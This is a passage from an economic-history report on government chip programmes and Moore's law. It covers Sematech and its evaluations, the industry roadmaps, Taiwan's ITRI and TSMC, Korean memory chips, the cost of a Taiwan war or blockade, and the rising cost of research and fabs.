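METI credits the association with the most advanced micro-processing of its time. Micro-processing forms very fine patterns on silicon, and lithography is its central step. The Computer History Museum's *Consortia pursue storage R&D projects* links the programme to Japan's lead in the 1980s in DRAM chips of 64 kilobits and more. However, METI is judging its predecessor's work, and the fact that the lead followed the project does not prove that the project caused it. According to a Japanese account in a report of the American National Academies,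 the firms did virtually no joint research during the 1980s, so they overtook the Americans after returning to separate work. Some delay is to be expected, because research from 1979 would take a few years to reach customers.

Japanese chips were also better made. An industry speaker in another National Academies report recalled that American suppliers used to argue with customers about whether an acceptable defect rate was 1 percent or perhaps 0.4 percent. A computer with 100 memory chips has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one bad chip if 1 percent are defective, and a 33 percent chance if 0.4 percent are. Buyers therefore had good reason to switch to a supplier with fewer defects, whether or not that supplier had belonged to a government project.

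### Trade protection and a consortium

Japan passed the United States in chip production in the mid-1980s. Andy Grove of Intel described the two countries' market shares as "X curves", because one line fell while the other rose. In 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called the decline of American chipmakers a matter of national security.

Trade protection came first, with a 1986 agreement in which Japan's government promised to stop its firms from dumping (selling chips abroad below cost) and to help foreign chipmakers sell more in Japan. The next year the US government judged that Japan had not kept these promises and put tariffs on some Japanese electronics. The ban on dumping in effect set a minimum price, which helped chipmakers at the expense of buyers, and the agreement probably contributed to the slower fall in DRAM prices in the late 1980s. The policy therefore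 worked against the cheaper components that computer makers everywhere expected from Moore's law.

Sematech, short for semiconductor manufacturing technology, was a research consortium. Its 14 founding members, including Intel, IBM, AT&T, Motorola, Texas Instruments and AMD, had about 80 percent of American chipmaking capacity, according to *Government as Network Catalyst* (Whetsell, Siciliano and colleagues, 2019). The firms incorporated it in August 1987, while Congress was still deciding whether to pay for part of it. The Congressional Budget Office wrote *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech* (1987) to help Congress decide.

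*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes how Sematech worked. The Department of Defense gave it up to $100 million a year for research, a little under half of its budget of about $200 million. Members paid 1 percent of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, so a firm with $50 million in sales paid 2 percent and one with $3 billion paid half a percent. Small companies such as Cypress Semiconductor complained that they could not afford to join. About 220 of the 400 technical staff in Austin, Texas, were on loan from members for six months to two and a half years. Sematech could not sell chips, and it turned away the American subsidiaries of Japanese firms.

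Federal payments continued for eight to ten years, depending on the account, for a total of about $800 million to $1 billion. Each year's grant was small compared with what firms already spent on research. Irwin and Klenow's sample of American chip companies, which left out IBM, AT&T and several other Sematech members, spent $3.2 billion on research in 1991, and the Pentagon's $100 million was about 3 percent of that.

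### From a shared factory to better suppliers

Sematech first planned to develop manufacturing processes in its own fab and pass the results to members. One early goal was to narrow the lines on a chip in steps from 0.80 to 0.25 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). According to Grindley, Mowery and Silverman in *SEMATECH and collaborative research*, that proved hard to achieve, and the consortium turned to the companies that make chipmaking equipment. Its spending on projects with them rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, out of a budget of $233 million. Its purchases of machines for its own lines fell from $119 million to $45 million in one year.

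The change made the research more useful to outsiders, because equipment makers want to sell their machines to everyone, while a chipmaker can keep a process it invents secret. At first Sematech made suppliers wait a year before selling non-members any equipment developed with its help. Suppliers and non-members objected strongly, and in late 1991 Sematech dropped the rule, though members could still get new machines six to nine months early. Suppliers were also free to sell abroad, so American defence money helped improve tools that foreign chipmakers could buy.

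LSI Logic and Micron announced in 1992 that they were leaving Sematech, and Harris followed in 1993. All three complained that it was giving money to equipment companies instead of developing processes for more advanced chips. Most other members were satisfied. Intel, which paid about $17 million a year, believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better yields and efficiency.

Federal funding ended in 1996 by mutual agreement. Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited* reports that the remaining members then paid more than they had before, which is good evidence that the research was worth its cost to them. It also suggests that the work no longer needed the subsidy by 1996, though the subsidy may have been necessary to persuade 14 competitors to try collaborating. By 1999 the consortium had reorganised as International SEMATECH, with foreign members.

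### What the evaluations measured

Economists first asked how Sematech affected its members' research spending. Irwin and Klenow described two possibilities. Firms may neglect research that mostly benefits their rivals, and a consortium can commit them to paying for it together, which would raise their spending. Or firms may be duplicating each other's work, and a consortium would lower their spending by doing it once. If 14 firms each spend $10 million on the same tests, running the tests once saves $130 million without losing any research. Irwin and Klenow thought only the first possibility justifies a subsidy, because firms already have good reason to share the cost of duplicated work without one.

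Irwin and Klenow used the accounts of 71 American companies from 1970 to 1993, six of them Sematech members. They compared the share of sales that members and non-members spent on research, allowing for each firm's usual level, its age and conditions in each year. Membership lowered that share by between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points. A fall of 1.4 points on the members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion is about $300 million a year. Irwin and Klenow concluded that members had mostly cut duplicated research. Their results for investment and productivity were too imprecise to support a conclusion.

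Flamm and Wang found serious problems in this study. Twelve of the 71 companies did not make semiconductors, and only 11 made a broad range of chips, as the members did. In the published table, the results for research as a share of sales and as a share of assets were swapped. When they reran the original data, one estimated fall shrank from 1.04 points to almost zero, but the version that gave large firms more weight still showed a fall of about 1.5 points. They then added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998, and the estimates became less precise and varied with the method used. They concluded that Sematech had probably reduced members' research spending somewhat, but that this did not settle whether it deserved a subsidy.

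They also rejected the claim that sharing research must reduce spending on it. Suppose two firms each need $30 million of groundwork before they can spend another $10 million on a product that will earn $35 million. Neither will start alone, because it would spend $40 million to earn $35 million. If they split the groundwork, each spends $25 million and makes a $10 million profit. Sharing then raises their combined research spending from nothing to $50 million.

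Link, Teece and Finan (1996) found evidence that this sometimes happened. In *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, they studied members' returns from a sample of projects completed by April 1993, and found that Sematech had advanced important technologies that firms could not have justified economically without a joint arrangement. But they counted only the members' gains, and their sample left out projects that were abandoned or still under way. Flamm and Wang also describe a doctoral thesis by John Horrigan on how share prices moved when Sematech announced technical results. Members that made both chips and computers, such as IBM, gained strongly. Specialised chipmakers such as Intel gained little, and some non-members seem to have benefited too.

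Whetsell and colleagues studied cooperation instead of money. They applied statistical models of network growth to alliances among 451 organisations in the industry between 1987 and 1999. In many networks, newcomers prefer to connect to members that already have many connections, so a few hubs emerge. Whetsell and colleagues proposed that the government sped up this process by creating ties among Sematech's members. They deliberately set aside the effects on performance, so even if they are right that the government helped firms find partners, this does not necessarily mean it led to faster chips.

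None of these studies can show how the American industry would have done without Sematech. Irwin and Klenow compared members with non-members, but non-members could buy the same improved equipment, so the comparison misses any benefit that reached both groups. Sematech's effect on the American recovery is also hard to separate from other changes. When the recovery began around 1988, the dollar had fallen sharply, the trade agreement was limiting Japanese competition, and microprocessors, Intel's strength, were gaining on memory chips.

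### A timetable for the industry

Sematech's most lasting product may have been a timetable. In 1992, under William Spencer, Noyce's successor as its head, the consortium adopted a new strategy. Its goal, according to Flamm's *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (2009), was to cut the time between nodes from three years to two. Members would pursue this goal through a roadmap, a joint plan of the technologies chipmakers would need and when they would need them.

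A new node requires many technologies to be ready at the same time. A lithography machine that prints finer lines is useless without a light-sensitive coating that can hold them and instruments that can measure them. If one of these is a year late, the suppliers of the others earn nothing from being on time, so each has reason to wait until it sees the others making progress. The roadmap gave them a common date. It also identified likely "showstoppers", problems without a known solution, so that researchers could work on them first. Antitrust authorities would normally worry about competitors agreeing on the timing of new products, but a 1984 American law gave registered research consortia partial immunity.

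A federal advisory body began work on a national roadmap with a workshop and report in 1992, and Sematech led the work after that. The first national roadmap appeared in 1994 and the last in 1997. International versions followed, backed by industry associations in the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Flamm knew of no other global high-technology industry in which all the main producers planned new manufacturing methods together in such detail.

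### Roadmap or rivalry

The timing partly supports Flamm's view that the roadmap sped up the cycle, because Sematech set its two-year goal in 1992 and the cycle shortened in the mid-1990s. But the published schedules lagged behind what firms were doing. The 1994 roadmap still assumed intervals of about three years, and the 250 nm node arrived a year earlier than it predicted. The roadmap did not adopt the two-year pace until its 1997 edition. Later editions kept forecasting a return to three years, which firms ignored.

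This pattern fits Moore's recollection that firms tried to beat the known date of the next node. Suppose two chipmakers would both earn more by introducing nodes every three years, because each fab would have longer to pay for itself. If one slows down while the other keeps to two years, the slower firm sells inferior chips for a year, so neither can risk slowing first. Flamm reports repeated calls for a slower cycle to improve profits, none of which had succeeded when he wrote.

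Competition between Intel and AMD is a narrower explanation that applies mainly to microprocessor prices. In *Why are semiconductor price indexes falling so fast*, Aizcorbe estimated that Intel's shrinking markups between 1993 and 1999 explain only about 6 points of an average quarterly price fall of 24 percent. She attributed almost all of the acceleration after 1995 to faster gains in quality. Competition with AMD may still have contributed to those gains by pushing Intel to bring out better chips sooner.

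Flamm estimates that the roadmap played a modest part in the fall in microprocessor prices. He credits cheaper manufacturing with about half of the fall, and better design and other causes, including competition, with the other half. He attributes between a sixth and a third of the manufacturing half to the move from three-year to two-year nodes. The one-third figure follows if each node halves the cost of a transistor. The cost then halves 1/3 times a year on a three-year cycle and 1/2 times a year on a two-year cycle, and the difference of 1/6 is a third of the faster rate. Overall, the faster cycle accounts for between 8 and 17 percent of the price fall.

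Neither explanation covers the whole industry. Prices began to fall faster for almost every kind of semiconductor after 1995, including simple diodes, which had been getting more expensive. Intel and AMD did not compete in diodes, and diodes do not need the newest node. Something broader, such as excess capacity or stronger competition worldwide, must have affected prices as well.

Competition and coordination together most plausibly explain the pace of new nodes. Competition gave firms a reason to move early, and coordination made it more likely that suppliers would be ready when they did. Flamm accepts that pressure from rivals around the world helped. He has some stake in Sematech's success, because he was one of the officials who encouraged it to admit foreign firms. The same firms were planning together and competing at the same time, so no one can measure how much competition and coordination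 each contributed.

### Which country leads and how fast the world moves

The Japanese and American programmes are better evidence that state support can change a country's position than that it can change the rate at which the world's best chips improve. The interval between nodes stayed at about three years while Japan's firms caught up with the Americans and passed them, and while the Americans began to recover. If the VLSI project had raised the world's rate of progress, the interval should have shortened in the early 1980s, when the project's results reached the factories. The interval might have lengthened without the project, since each node was harder than the last, but there is no direct evidence of this.

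Copying a successful programme did not guarantee the lead either. In 1996 Japan's main electronics companies set up Selete, a consortium modelled on Sematech, with a budget of about $100 million. According to the trade publication Design & Reuse, competition from Taiwan, South Korea and the West later cut Japanese firms' share of world chip production to below 30 percent.

The roadmaps are the part of these programs most likely to have changed the pace of Moore's law worldwide. Over ten years, a two-year cycle gives five nodes and a 32-fold rise in density, while a three-year cycle gives a little over three nodes and a tenfold rise. If coordination caused even a quarter of that speed-up, it mattered more to Moore's law than any gain in one country's market share. Any such gain in pace went to the whole industry, because a timetable for suppliers works only if suppliers and customers around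 the world follow it. Federal money helped set up the roadmap process and stopped just as the faster cycle began.

Government support for chip research can help the world's chipmakers while doing little for the local industry, as it did in Belgium. The government of Flanders founded IMEC, a research centre, in 1984 to start a Belgian chip industry. By 2005 its budget was about $280 million, roughly twice Sematech's, and chipmakers from many countries were paying it to develop their technology. In 2009 Flamm could still find no major chip or equipment factory in Belgium.

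## Taiwan, South Korea and the absence of war in East Asia

Taiwan's government bought an outdated American chipmaking process, and the island now makes most of the world's most advanced logic chips. South Korea became the largest producer of memory chips. Both have unresolved conflicts. China claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force, and the fighting in Korea ended in 1953 with an armistice, not a peace treaty. No war has reached a major fab in either place, so nobody knows how Moore's law would fare without those fabs.

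### ITRI and the RCA licence

In 1973 Y.S. Sun, Taiwan's economics minister, merged three government laboratories into the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI). According to the National Academies' *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute*, Sun worked out his plan with Pan Wen-Yuan, an engineer at the American electronics company RCA. They concluded that Taiwan needed a chip industry, would have to acquire American technology to build one, and should recruit ethnic Chinese engineers who worked for American firms.

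Many officials and overseas experts disagreed. According to the Taipei Times (2025), some thought the plan too risky because even Western firms struggled with the technology, while others wanted the government to encourage innovation but stay out of manufacturing. Sun went ahead, and in 1976 ITRI signed a ten-year licence with RCA that covered chip design, masks, fabrication, packaging, testing and production management, according to the think tank ISDP (2025). ITRI also sent engineers to RCA for training. The first group had 19 engineers according to the Taipei Times, and 35 to 40 according to Business Next, a Taiwanese magazine.

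RCA sold the process cheaply because it was old. Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (2024) gives the process's line width as 7.5 microns, while Business Next puts the American leading edge at 3 microns. If each node narrows the lines by 30 percent, the gap was between two and three nodes. At three years a node, Taiwan started nearly eight years behind, further back than the Soviet Union was in the 1980s. But the process was reliable, and ITRI's engineers learned every step from people who used it daily, whereas Soviet engineers had to work backwards from finished chips.

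ITRI opened a demonstration factory in 1977 and turned the operation into a company, United Microelectronics (UMC), in 1980. The South China Morning Post's *Taiwan became top chip manufacturer with US help. Can it stay there?* calls UMC Taiwan's first semiconductor company. The government also opened a science park beside ITRI in Hsinchu in 1980.

### TSMC and the pooling of orders

In 1985 Taiwan's government recruited Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, to run ITRI. He founded TSMC in 1987 and, according to SEMI's *Oral History Interview Morris Chang*, chaired it while holding senior posts at ITRI until 1994.

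Accounts of the government's founding stake in TSMC differ. Nenni (2012), in *A Brief History of TSMC*, puts it at 21 percent, with 28 percent held by Philips, the Dutch electronics company, and the rest by private investors. The state's contribution went beyond shares, because TSMC leased its first production line from the ministry and ITRI. The Chip History Center gives TSMC's paid-in capital as NT$1.38 billion, or $40 million to $50 million at 1987 exchange rates. The US government was about to give Sematech roughly twice that amount every year.

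The leased line printed features of 2.5 to 3 microns when Sematech was aiming for 0.80, so TSMC began about three nodes behind. Its advantage was commercial, because as a foundry it made only other firms' designs and so did not compete with its customers. According to the OECD's *The chip landscape*, the average fab for advanced logic can now process 72,000 wafers a month, measured in 200-millimetre equivalents. A designer that needs 7,200 would use only a tenth of such a fab, but ten designers of that size can fill it. Pooling orders gave small firms access to modern fabs and gave TSMC the volume that raises yields. It also concentrated the production of many competing companies in Taiwan.

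### Korean credit and memory chips

South Korea's government relied on large private groups. It took control of the commercial banks in the early 1960s and steered cheap loans to companies that would build the industries it wanted, a policy called directed credit. Interest rates on these loans were often below inflation. If a firm borrows 100 won for a year at 10 percent while prices rise 15 percent, it repays 110 won that are worth about 96 won at start-of-year prices. The bank and ultimately its depositors pay part of the cost of any factory built with the loan.

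This policy helped chipmaking mostly indirectly. Its largest push, in the 1970s, favoured steel, ships, chemicals and machinery, and Samsung committed to DRAM only in 1983, with a design licensed from the American firm Micron. By then Samsung was a large group that could cover years of losses in one business with profits from others. The state also organised joint DRAM research among Korean firms from 1986. The American trade agreement with Japan that year helped by keeping memory prices up while Samsung was trying to enter the market.

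*Slowing Moore's Law* notes that Samsung, as a government-backed group equal to about a fifth of South Korea's economy, could still pay for memory fabs on its own when competitors were sharing the cost. A company that keeps building through a slump has new capacity when demand returns. This strategy suits DRAM, where chips from different makers are close substitutes.

### Who makes advanced chips now

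In the OECD's count of fabs up to September 2025, Taiwan had capacity for 1.55 million wafers a month of logic below 20 nanometres, the United States 0.84 million and China 0.39 million. Kotasthane (2025), in *The Chip Landscape*, estimates from the OECD's chart that South Korea had about as much as China, so Taiwan had about half of the four's combined capacity. The sub-20-nanometre class is much broader than the leading edge because it includes processes more than ten years old, such as those in many of Intel's American plants.

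Narrower measures show more concentration. Bloomberg Economics, in an analysis reprinted by Insurance Journal (2026), puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic at 62 percent, based on 2024 capacity. The Boston Consulting Group has estimated shares below 10 nanometres. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, reports the group's figures for Taiwan and South Korea, and the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Semiconductors Power the Modern World* reports the figure for the United States. TrendForce's own forecast, made in March 2025, appears in I-Connect007's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030*.

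| Estimate | Year | Taiwan | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group, below 10 nm | 2022 | 69% | 31% | 0% |
| Bloomberg Economics, most advanced logic | 2024 | 62% | no figure | no figure |
| TrendForce, advanced nodes | 2030 (forecast) | 58% | no figure | over 20% |
| Boston Consulting Group, below 10 nm | 2032 (forecast) | 47% | 9% | 28% |

TSMC's share of foundry revenue is still growing. It took 69.9 percent in 2025, while Samsung took 7.2 percent (Chang and Huang, *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market*, 2026). Its share then reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). These figures include TSMC's plants abroad, but most of its output comes from Taiwan.

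South Korea leads in memory. The OECD puts its capacity for DRAM and flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, at 4.58 million wafers a month, about twice that of China or Japan. AI processors need stacks of fast DRAM beside the computing dies. Samsung and SK Hynix make these stacks in South Korea and Micron makes them in Japan, according to AnandTech's *Impact of Taiwanese Earthquake on DRAM Output to be Negligible in Q2*. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI processors, according to Stanford University's AI Index, which Yeh (2026) summarises in *Taiwan critical to AI hardware resilience*. Taiwan and South Korea are poor substitutes for each other in this market because an AI processor needs parts from both.

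### What peace meant

The United States, the leading chipmaking country, fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953 and in Vietnam until 1973, but the fighting never reached its factories. The Korean War devastated South Korea, but it ended five years before Kilby built his first chip. During the Vietnam War, the main fabs were in the United States, Europe and Japan.

China shelled islands held by Taiwan's government in 1954–55 and again in 1958, when Taiwan had no chip industry to lose. In 1995 and 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, and the United States sent aircraft carriers to the area. TSMC was then a growing foundry still well behind Intel. Tension rose sharply again in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Only this crisis came after production of the most advanced logic chips had moved to Taiwan. North Korea's shelling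 of a South Korean island in 2010 killed four people but did not affect the memory plants.

Leading-edge chipmaking has depended on peace in the Taiwan Strait for less than ten years. Before about 2017, a war there would have hurt the industry badly, but Intel could have continued to the next node in the United States. The sixty-year record of Moore's law therefore contains very little evidence about the risk of such a war, which is now the risk that worries people most.

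The conflict with China even helped ITRI, the institute that started the industry. Taiwan has had compulsory military service since 1949, and science and engineering graduates could serve at ITRI instead of in the armed forces. According to the National Academies' account, about 400 a year did so, each staying for at least four years.

### Deterrence and luck

The case for deterrence is that each side had strong reasons not to fight. Bloomberg Economics lists American military superiority, shown most clearly by the carriers of 1996, among the supports of the old status quo, along with Beijing's patience, Taipei's caution about its own identity, and growing trade across the strait. Trade and chips also made the prospect of war more expensive. People in Taiwan often call the chip industry a "silicon shield", meaning that China and the United States both need it too much to risk it. Bloomberg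 had earlier estimated, in The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, that a war would cost $10 trillion, and found some reassurance in how high the cost would be for everyone. USIP's *Costly Conflict* adds that even a limited Chinese move could grow into a wider war.

Deterrence explains less of the peace in earlier decades, because China was too weak to invade for much of that time. As late as 2003, the Pentagon judged that Taiwan's air force and navy were smaller than China's but still better. China now has the world's largest navy and three aircraft carriers, and Bloomberg Economics thinks a repeat of the 1996 US carrier deployment would have far less effect.

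High costs do not guarantee restraint either. Rhodium Group's *If China Attacks Taiwan*, written with the German Marshall Fund, considers an invasion that fails after several months with the loss of about 100,000 Chinese personnel. Its contributors expect severe damage to China's economy and army, but warn that Xi Jinping, China's leader, could misjudge these costs or decide that letting Taiwan separate permanently would be worse for him. Deterrence also offers little protection against accidents. Chinese and Taiwanese forces now operate so close together that a collision could start a crisis neither side wanted.

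Deterrence probably mattered in 1996 and since, but it relied on a military balance that has shifted, and avoiding war also took some luck whenever armed forces met at close range. Bloomberg Economics considers war unlikely soon but thinks the risk is rising. *What a Taiwan war would mean* (Dobell, 2026) quotes the first sentence of this year's regional assessment by the International Institute for Strategic Studies: "The Asia-Pacific can no longer be classified as fully at peace." The short-term signs are mixed. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Course à l'IA* (2026), Chinese military pressure was broadly stable in the first half of 2026, and flights near Taiwan fell sharply around the May summit between Xi and Donald Trump.

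### The earthquake of 1999

The closest event to a physical test was an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 that struck central Taiwan on 21 September 1999. Hsinchu, north of the epicentre, had 28 fabs, six of them TSMC's. TSMC (1999) reported the same day that its buildings and its air, water and power systems had withstood the shock. Standby power had let staff shut the machines down in an orderly way, but TSMC explained in another release (1999) that production could not restart without full grid power.

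In Semiconductor Digest's account of the recovery, TSMC had a quarter of its usual electricity on the third day and all of it on the fifth, when output was 20 percent of normal. Output reached 90 percent on the eighth day. If TSMC made nothing for the first four days and output then rose evenly, it lost just under six days of production, or about 6 percent of three months' output. UMC had 90 percent of its machinery running again by 27 September, according to its *Return to Production for 90% of Fab Equipment* (1999), and found less damage than it had first estimated.

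The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that spot prices of some commodity chips immediately rose from $14.50 to as much as $17, an increase of up to 17 percent, although some analysts doubted that the rise would last. Taiwan's government estimated the lost production at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Later earthquakes did less harm. TrendForce expected the April 2024 earthquake to have a negligible effect on quarterly DRAM output. After the December 2025 earthquake, TrendForce's *Dec. 27 Taiwan Quake* reached the same conclusion for chips generally, because companies could draw on spare capacity and stocks.

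These cases show that well-built fabs can recover from a natural shock within days or weeks. In 1999 the power came back, ships and aircraft kept bringing supplies, and engineers could go to work safely. A war or a long blockade could remove all of those conditions at once, so the quick recovery is weak evidence of how the fabs would fare in either.

### Estimates of a war or blockade

Bloomberg Economics published its latest estimates on 10 February 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*. Using 2024 capacity, Bloomberg estimates that losing Taiwan would remove 62 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips and 31 percent of less advanced ones. It assumes that industries would cut production in proportion to their missing chips, because a car or phone that lacks one essential chip cannot be finished.

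| | Blockade | War between China and the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Output of advanced electronics | −60% | −75% outside China |
| Output of industries that use older chips | −30% | −65% outside China |
| World GDP, first year | −5.3% | −9.6% |
| Taiwan's GDP | −12.5% | −40% |
| China's GDP | −8.9% | −11% |
| United States' GDP | −3.2% | −6.6% |

The war scenario is worse for older chips because China, which has 32 percent of world capacity, would also stop exporting its own. With Taiwan's 31 percent, that accounts for 63 of the 65 percent in the table. Lost shipping, materials and packaging account for the rest, and they also reduce production of advanced chips outside Taiwan.

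Bloomberg assumes for simplicity that both scenarios last a year, though it thinks a war of a few months is more plausible and that a blockade would probably end much sooner. The proportional rule could also overstate or understate the losses. Stockpiles would reduce them, and firms would probably save scarce chips for their most valuable products. But if no other plant can make a particular chip, production of everything that contains it stops, and in Bloomberg's extreme case world output falls by more than 15 percent. The war scenario also assumes that neither power strikes the other's homeland or uses nuclear weapons.

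Bloomberg's model measures lost production but not delays to later nodes. TSMC's planned step from N2 to A14 raises logic density by about 8 percent a year. By a rough calculation, a blockade that postponed every later node by one year would leave the best chips about 7 percent less dense than planned at any given date. When density doubled every two years, the same delay would have left them 29 percent less dense. A short interruption would therefore do far more harm by cutting chip production than by delaying progress.

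A longer interruption could be much worse. TSMC pays for new nodes from its sales, which were $122.5 billion in 2025, and it depends on its engineers staying and continuing to work together. Bloomberg expects that even undamaged fabs might need months to resume exports after standing idle. Other firms could take over only part of the work, because a chip designed for TSMC's process needs substantial redesign before Samsung or Intel can make it.

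A war over Taiwan would also harm chipmaking in South Korea, the other centre of advanced production, even if no fighting reached Korean soil. In Bloomberg's scenario, South Korea's GDP falls by 23 percent, more than twice as much as China's, partly because the fighting disrupts Korean ports.

### What new fabs abroad would change

The Boston Consulting Group forecast that 44 percent of capacity below 10 nanometres would be outside Taiwan and South Korea by 2032, most of it in the United States. This depends on companies completing their plans, which American subsidies under the CHIPS Act encouraged. TrendForce has since raised its forecast for the United States to about 28 percent by 2030, according to SemiMedia.

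TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion in July 2026, for ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that the finished site would have about 30 percent of the company's capacity at 2 nanometres and beyond. The first Arizona fab makes 4 nm chips, and TSMC expects volume production of 3 nm chips there in the second half of 2027, about four years after production on N3E, a 3 nm process, began in Taiwan. A third fab, for the N2 and A16 processes, has been under construction since 2025. For now, TSMC would lose all production at its newest node if it lost its fabs in Taiwan.

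Taiwan is also still building chip plants. Its economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, counted 16 fabs and advanced packaging plants under construction or planned there, according to the Taiwanese site TechNews (2026). He said in July that the United States was unlikely to match TSMC's capacity on the island, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026). Kung was answering Trump's claim that American production would reach half of the market, and both men had political reasons to favour their own country's prospects.

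Fabs abroad would help most if they could operate without Taiwan. An Arizona fab that sends its wafers to Taiwan for packaging, or buys essential materials there, would have to stop production soon after Taiwan did. The planned packaging plants would remove one of these dependencies. If the silicon shield is real, fabs abroad may also weaken deterrence, because the United States would have less reason to defend Taiwan if it needed Taiwan's chips less. This effect is probably small for now, since most of the newest capacity would stay in Taiwan and the United States has other strategic reasons to support the island.

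## The rising cost of each step and the case of EUV lithography

TSMC's plan to spend $265 billion in Arizona averages about $20 billion per facility, counting fabs, packaging plants and research centres. In 1998 a new fab cost about $1.5 billion. Research spending has also grown steeply, so the steady pace of Moore's law depended on ever more money. The trend could therefore slow if companies stopped raising their spending, even without a war or an embargo.

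### Eighteen times the research effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much more research each doubling takes. They treat growth as the product of two numbers:

growth rate of transistor counts = research productivity × number of researchers

If the number of researchers rises while the growth rate stays the same, research productivity falls by the same factor. They used a constant growth rate of 35 percent a year, the continuous rate that doubles a quantity every two years (ln 2 / 2 ≈ 0.35).

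To measure research effort, they added up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment makers from around the world, then divided each year's total by the average income of American men with a college degree. The result is the number of such people the money could have hired. If spending rises tenfold while that income rises fivefold, for example, research effort doubles.

Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 on this measure, so research productivity fell by about 6.8 percent a year, halving roughly every ten years. The size of the rise depends on which spending counts as chip research.

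| Spending counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Yearly fall in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% |
| Each firm's research, scaled by its share of patents in semiconductors | 8-fold | 4.8% |
| The same, with half weight for conglomerates and newer memory makers | 11-fold | 5.6% |
| All research at specialist chip firms, with patent scaling and half weight for conglomerates | 26-fold | 7.6% |
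| Intel alone, scaled by patents | 347-fold | 13.6% |

The Intel figure is a poor measure of the industry, because Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of chip research in 1971 and then grew into one of the industry's largest firms. The eightfold estimate is the most cautious. Semiconductors made up 75 percent of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8 percent in 2010, so counting all of Intel's later research would exaggerate the effort that went into chips.

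The result could still be too high. The data may miss small firms from the early 1970s, which would make the starting point too low, and researchers may duplicate more of one another's work as their numbers grow. Halving the growth rate of effort, which Bloom and colleagues consider an extreme correction, would still leave a rise of about fourfold (the square root of 18).

### Objections to the measure

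In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues first object to how Bloom and colleagues measure an idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold over the same period, because chips gained over a million times as many transistors in 2014 as in 1971.

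This is a good objection to the original paper's title, but it matters less for Moore's law, which is a claim about percentage growth. Guzey and colleagues accept that the unit used to measure ideas does not affect whether a constant number of researchers can sustain such growth.

They also try to eliminate the 18-fold rise by changing their assumptions. They first halve the eightfold estimate, assuming that more semiconductor research now goes into products such as solar cells and sensors. They then assume that the most gifted engineers have moved to software, leaving chip researchers with a quarter as many ideas each, which cancels the remaining rise. Finally, they suppose that older, more bureaucratic firms make research twice as hard, which would mean that good ideas have become easier to find.

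Only the eightfold estimate in this calculation rests on data about chip research. Guzey and colleagues offer the rest to test how fragile the result is, and they find it implausible that the number of researchers needed for a doubling stayed constant. Their point about talent has some merit, because Bloom and colleagues use wages to adjust for ability, and pay varies much less than talent does. For example, Steve Wozniak, who went on to design Apple's first computers, earned about $25,000 as an engineer in 1976, only 22 percent more than the average male graduate.

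Bloom and colleagues replied in September 2021 by asking whether anyone believes the same effective number of researchers worked on Moore's law in 1975 and 2005. The exact multiple is uncertain, but a large rise in research effort is hard to dispute.

### If the effort stopped growing

Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity may have fallen because progress used up the easier ideas. On that assumption, their figures give a rough forecast of what would happen if research effort stayed at one level. Let n be the rate at which effort used to grow and g₀ the old growth rate of transistor counts. After t years of constant effort, the growth rate is

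g = g₀ / (1 + n × t)

If research effort were frozen, with n at 6.7 percent (18-fold growth over 43 years), the growth rate would halve after 15 years, and transistor counts would then double every four years instead of two. With the eightfold estimate, this would take about 21 years. Cutting research effort in half would slow the doubling to four years immediately.

These figures make recent progress look better than it was, because they assume that the two-year doubling continued. If progress is measured by density, and density now doubles about every nine years, as TSMC's plans imply, growth is less than a quarter of its old rate even though firms are still spending heavily. *Below the Surface* (2026) cites Moore's law as a case in which physical limits and rising costs operate together and are hard to separate.

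Walden Rhines, who ran the design-software company Mentor Graphics, is more optimistic. In Scientific American's *Moore's Law and the Future of Solid-State Electronics*, he treats Moore's law as a special case of the learning curve and expects the cost of a switch to keep falling indefinitely, whatever device replaces the transistor. His evidence is that the cost has always fallen as output grew, which does not guarantee that it will continue to fall. On his account, the cost falls only as cumulative output grows, so slower growth delays the savings. Cumulative output doubles in about two years if it grows 40 percent a year, but the same doubling, and so the same saving, takes more than seven years at 10 percent.

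### Rock's law and the firms that dropped out

Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, observed that the cost of chipmaking equipment doubled about every four years. People now call this Rock's law and usually apply it to whole fabs. *Slowing Moore's Law* collects estimates of the cost of a new fab, shown here without adjustment for inflation. The last row is the average for TSMC's Arizona site, which includes plants that are not fabs.

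| Year | Cost of a new fab |
|---|---|
| 1998 | $1.5 billion |
| 2004 | $2 billion |
| 2007 | $3 billion |
| 2010 | $5 billion |
| 2017, for 7 nm | $10–12 billion |
| 2017, for 5 nm | $14–18 billion |
| 2026, Arizona average | about $20 billion |

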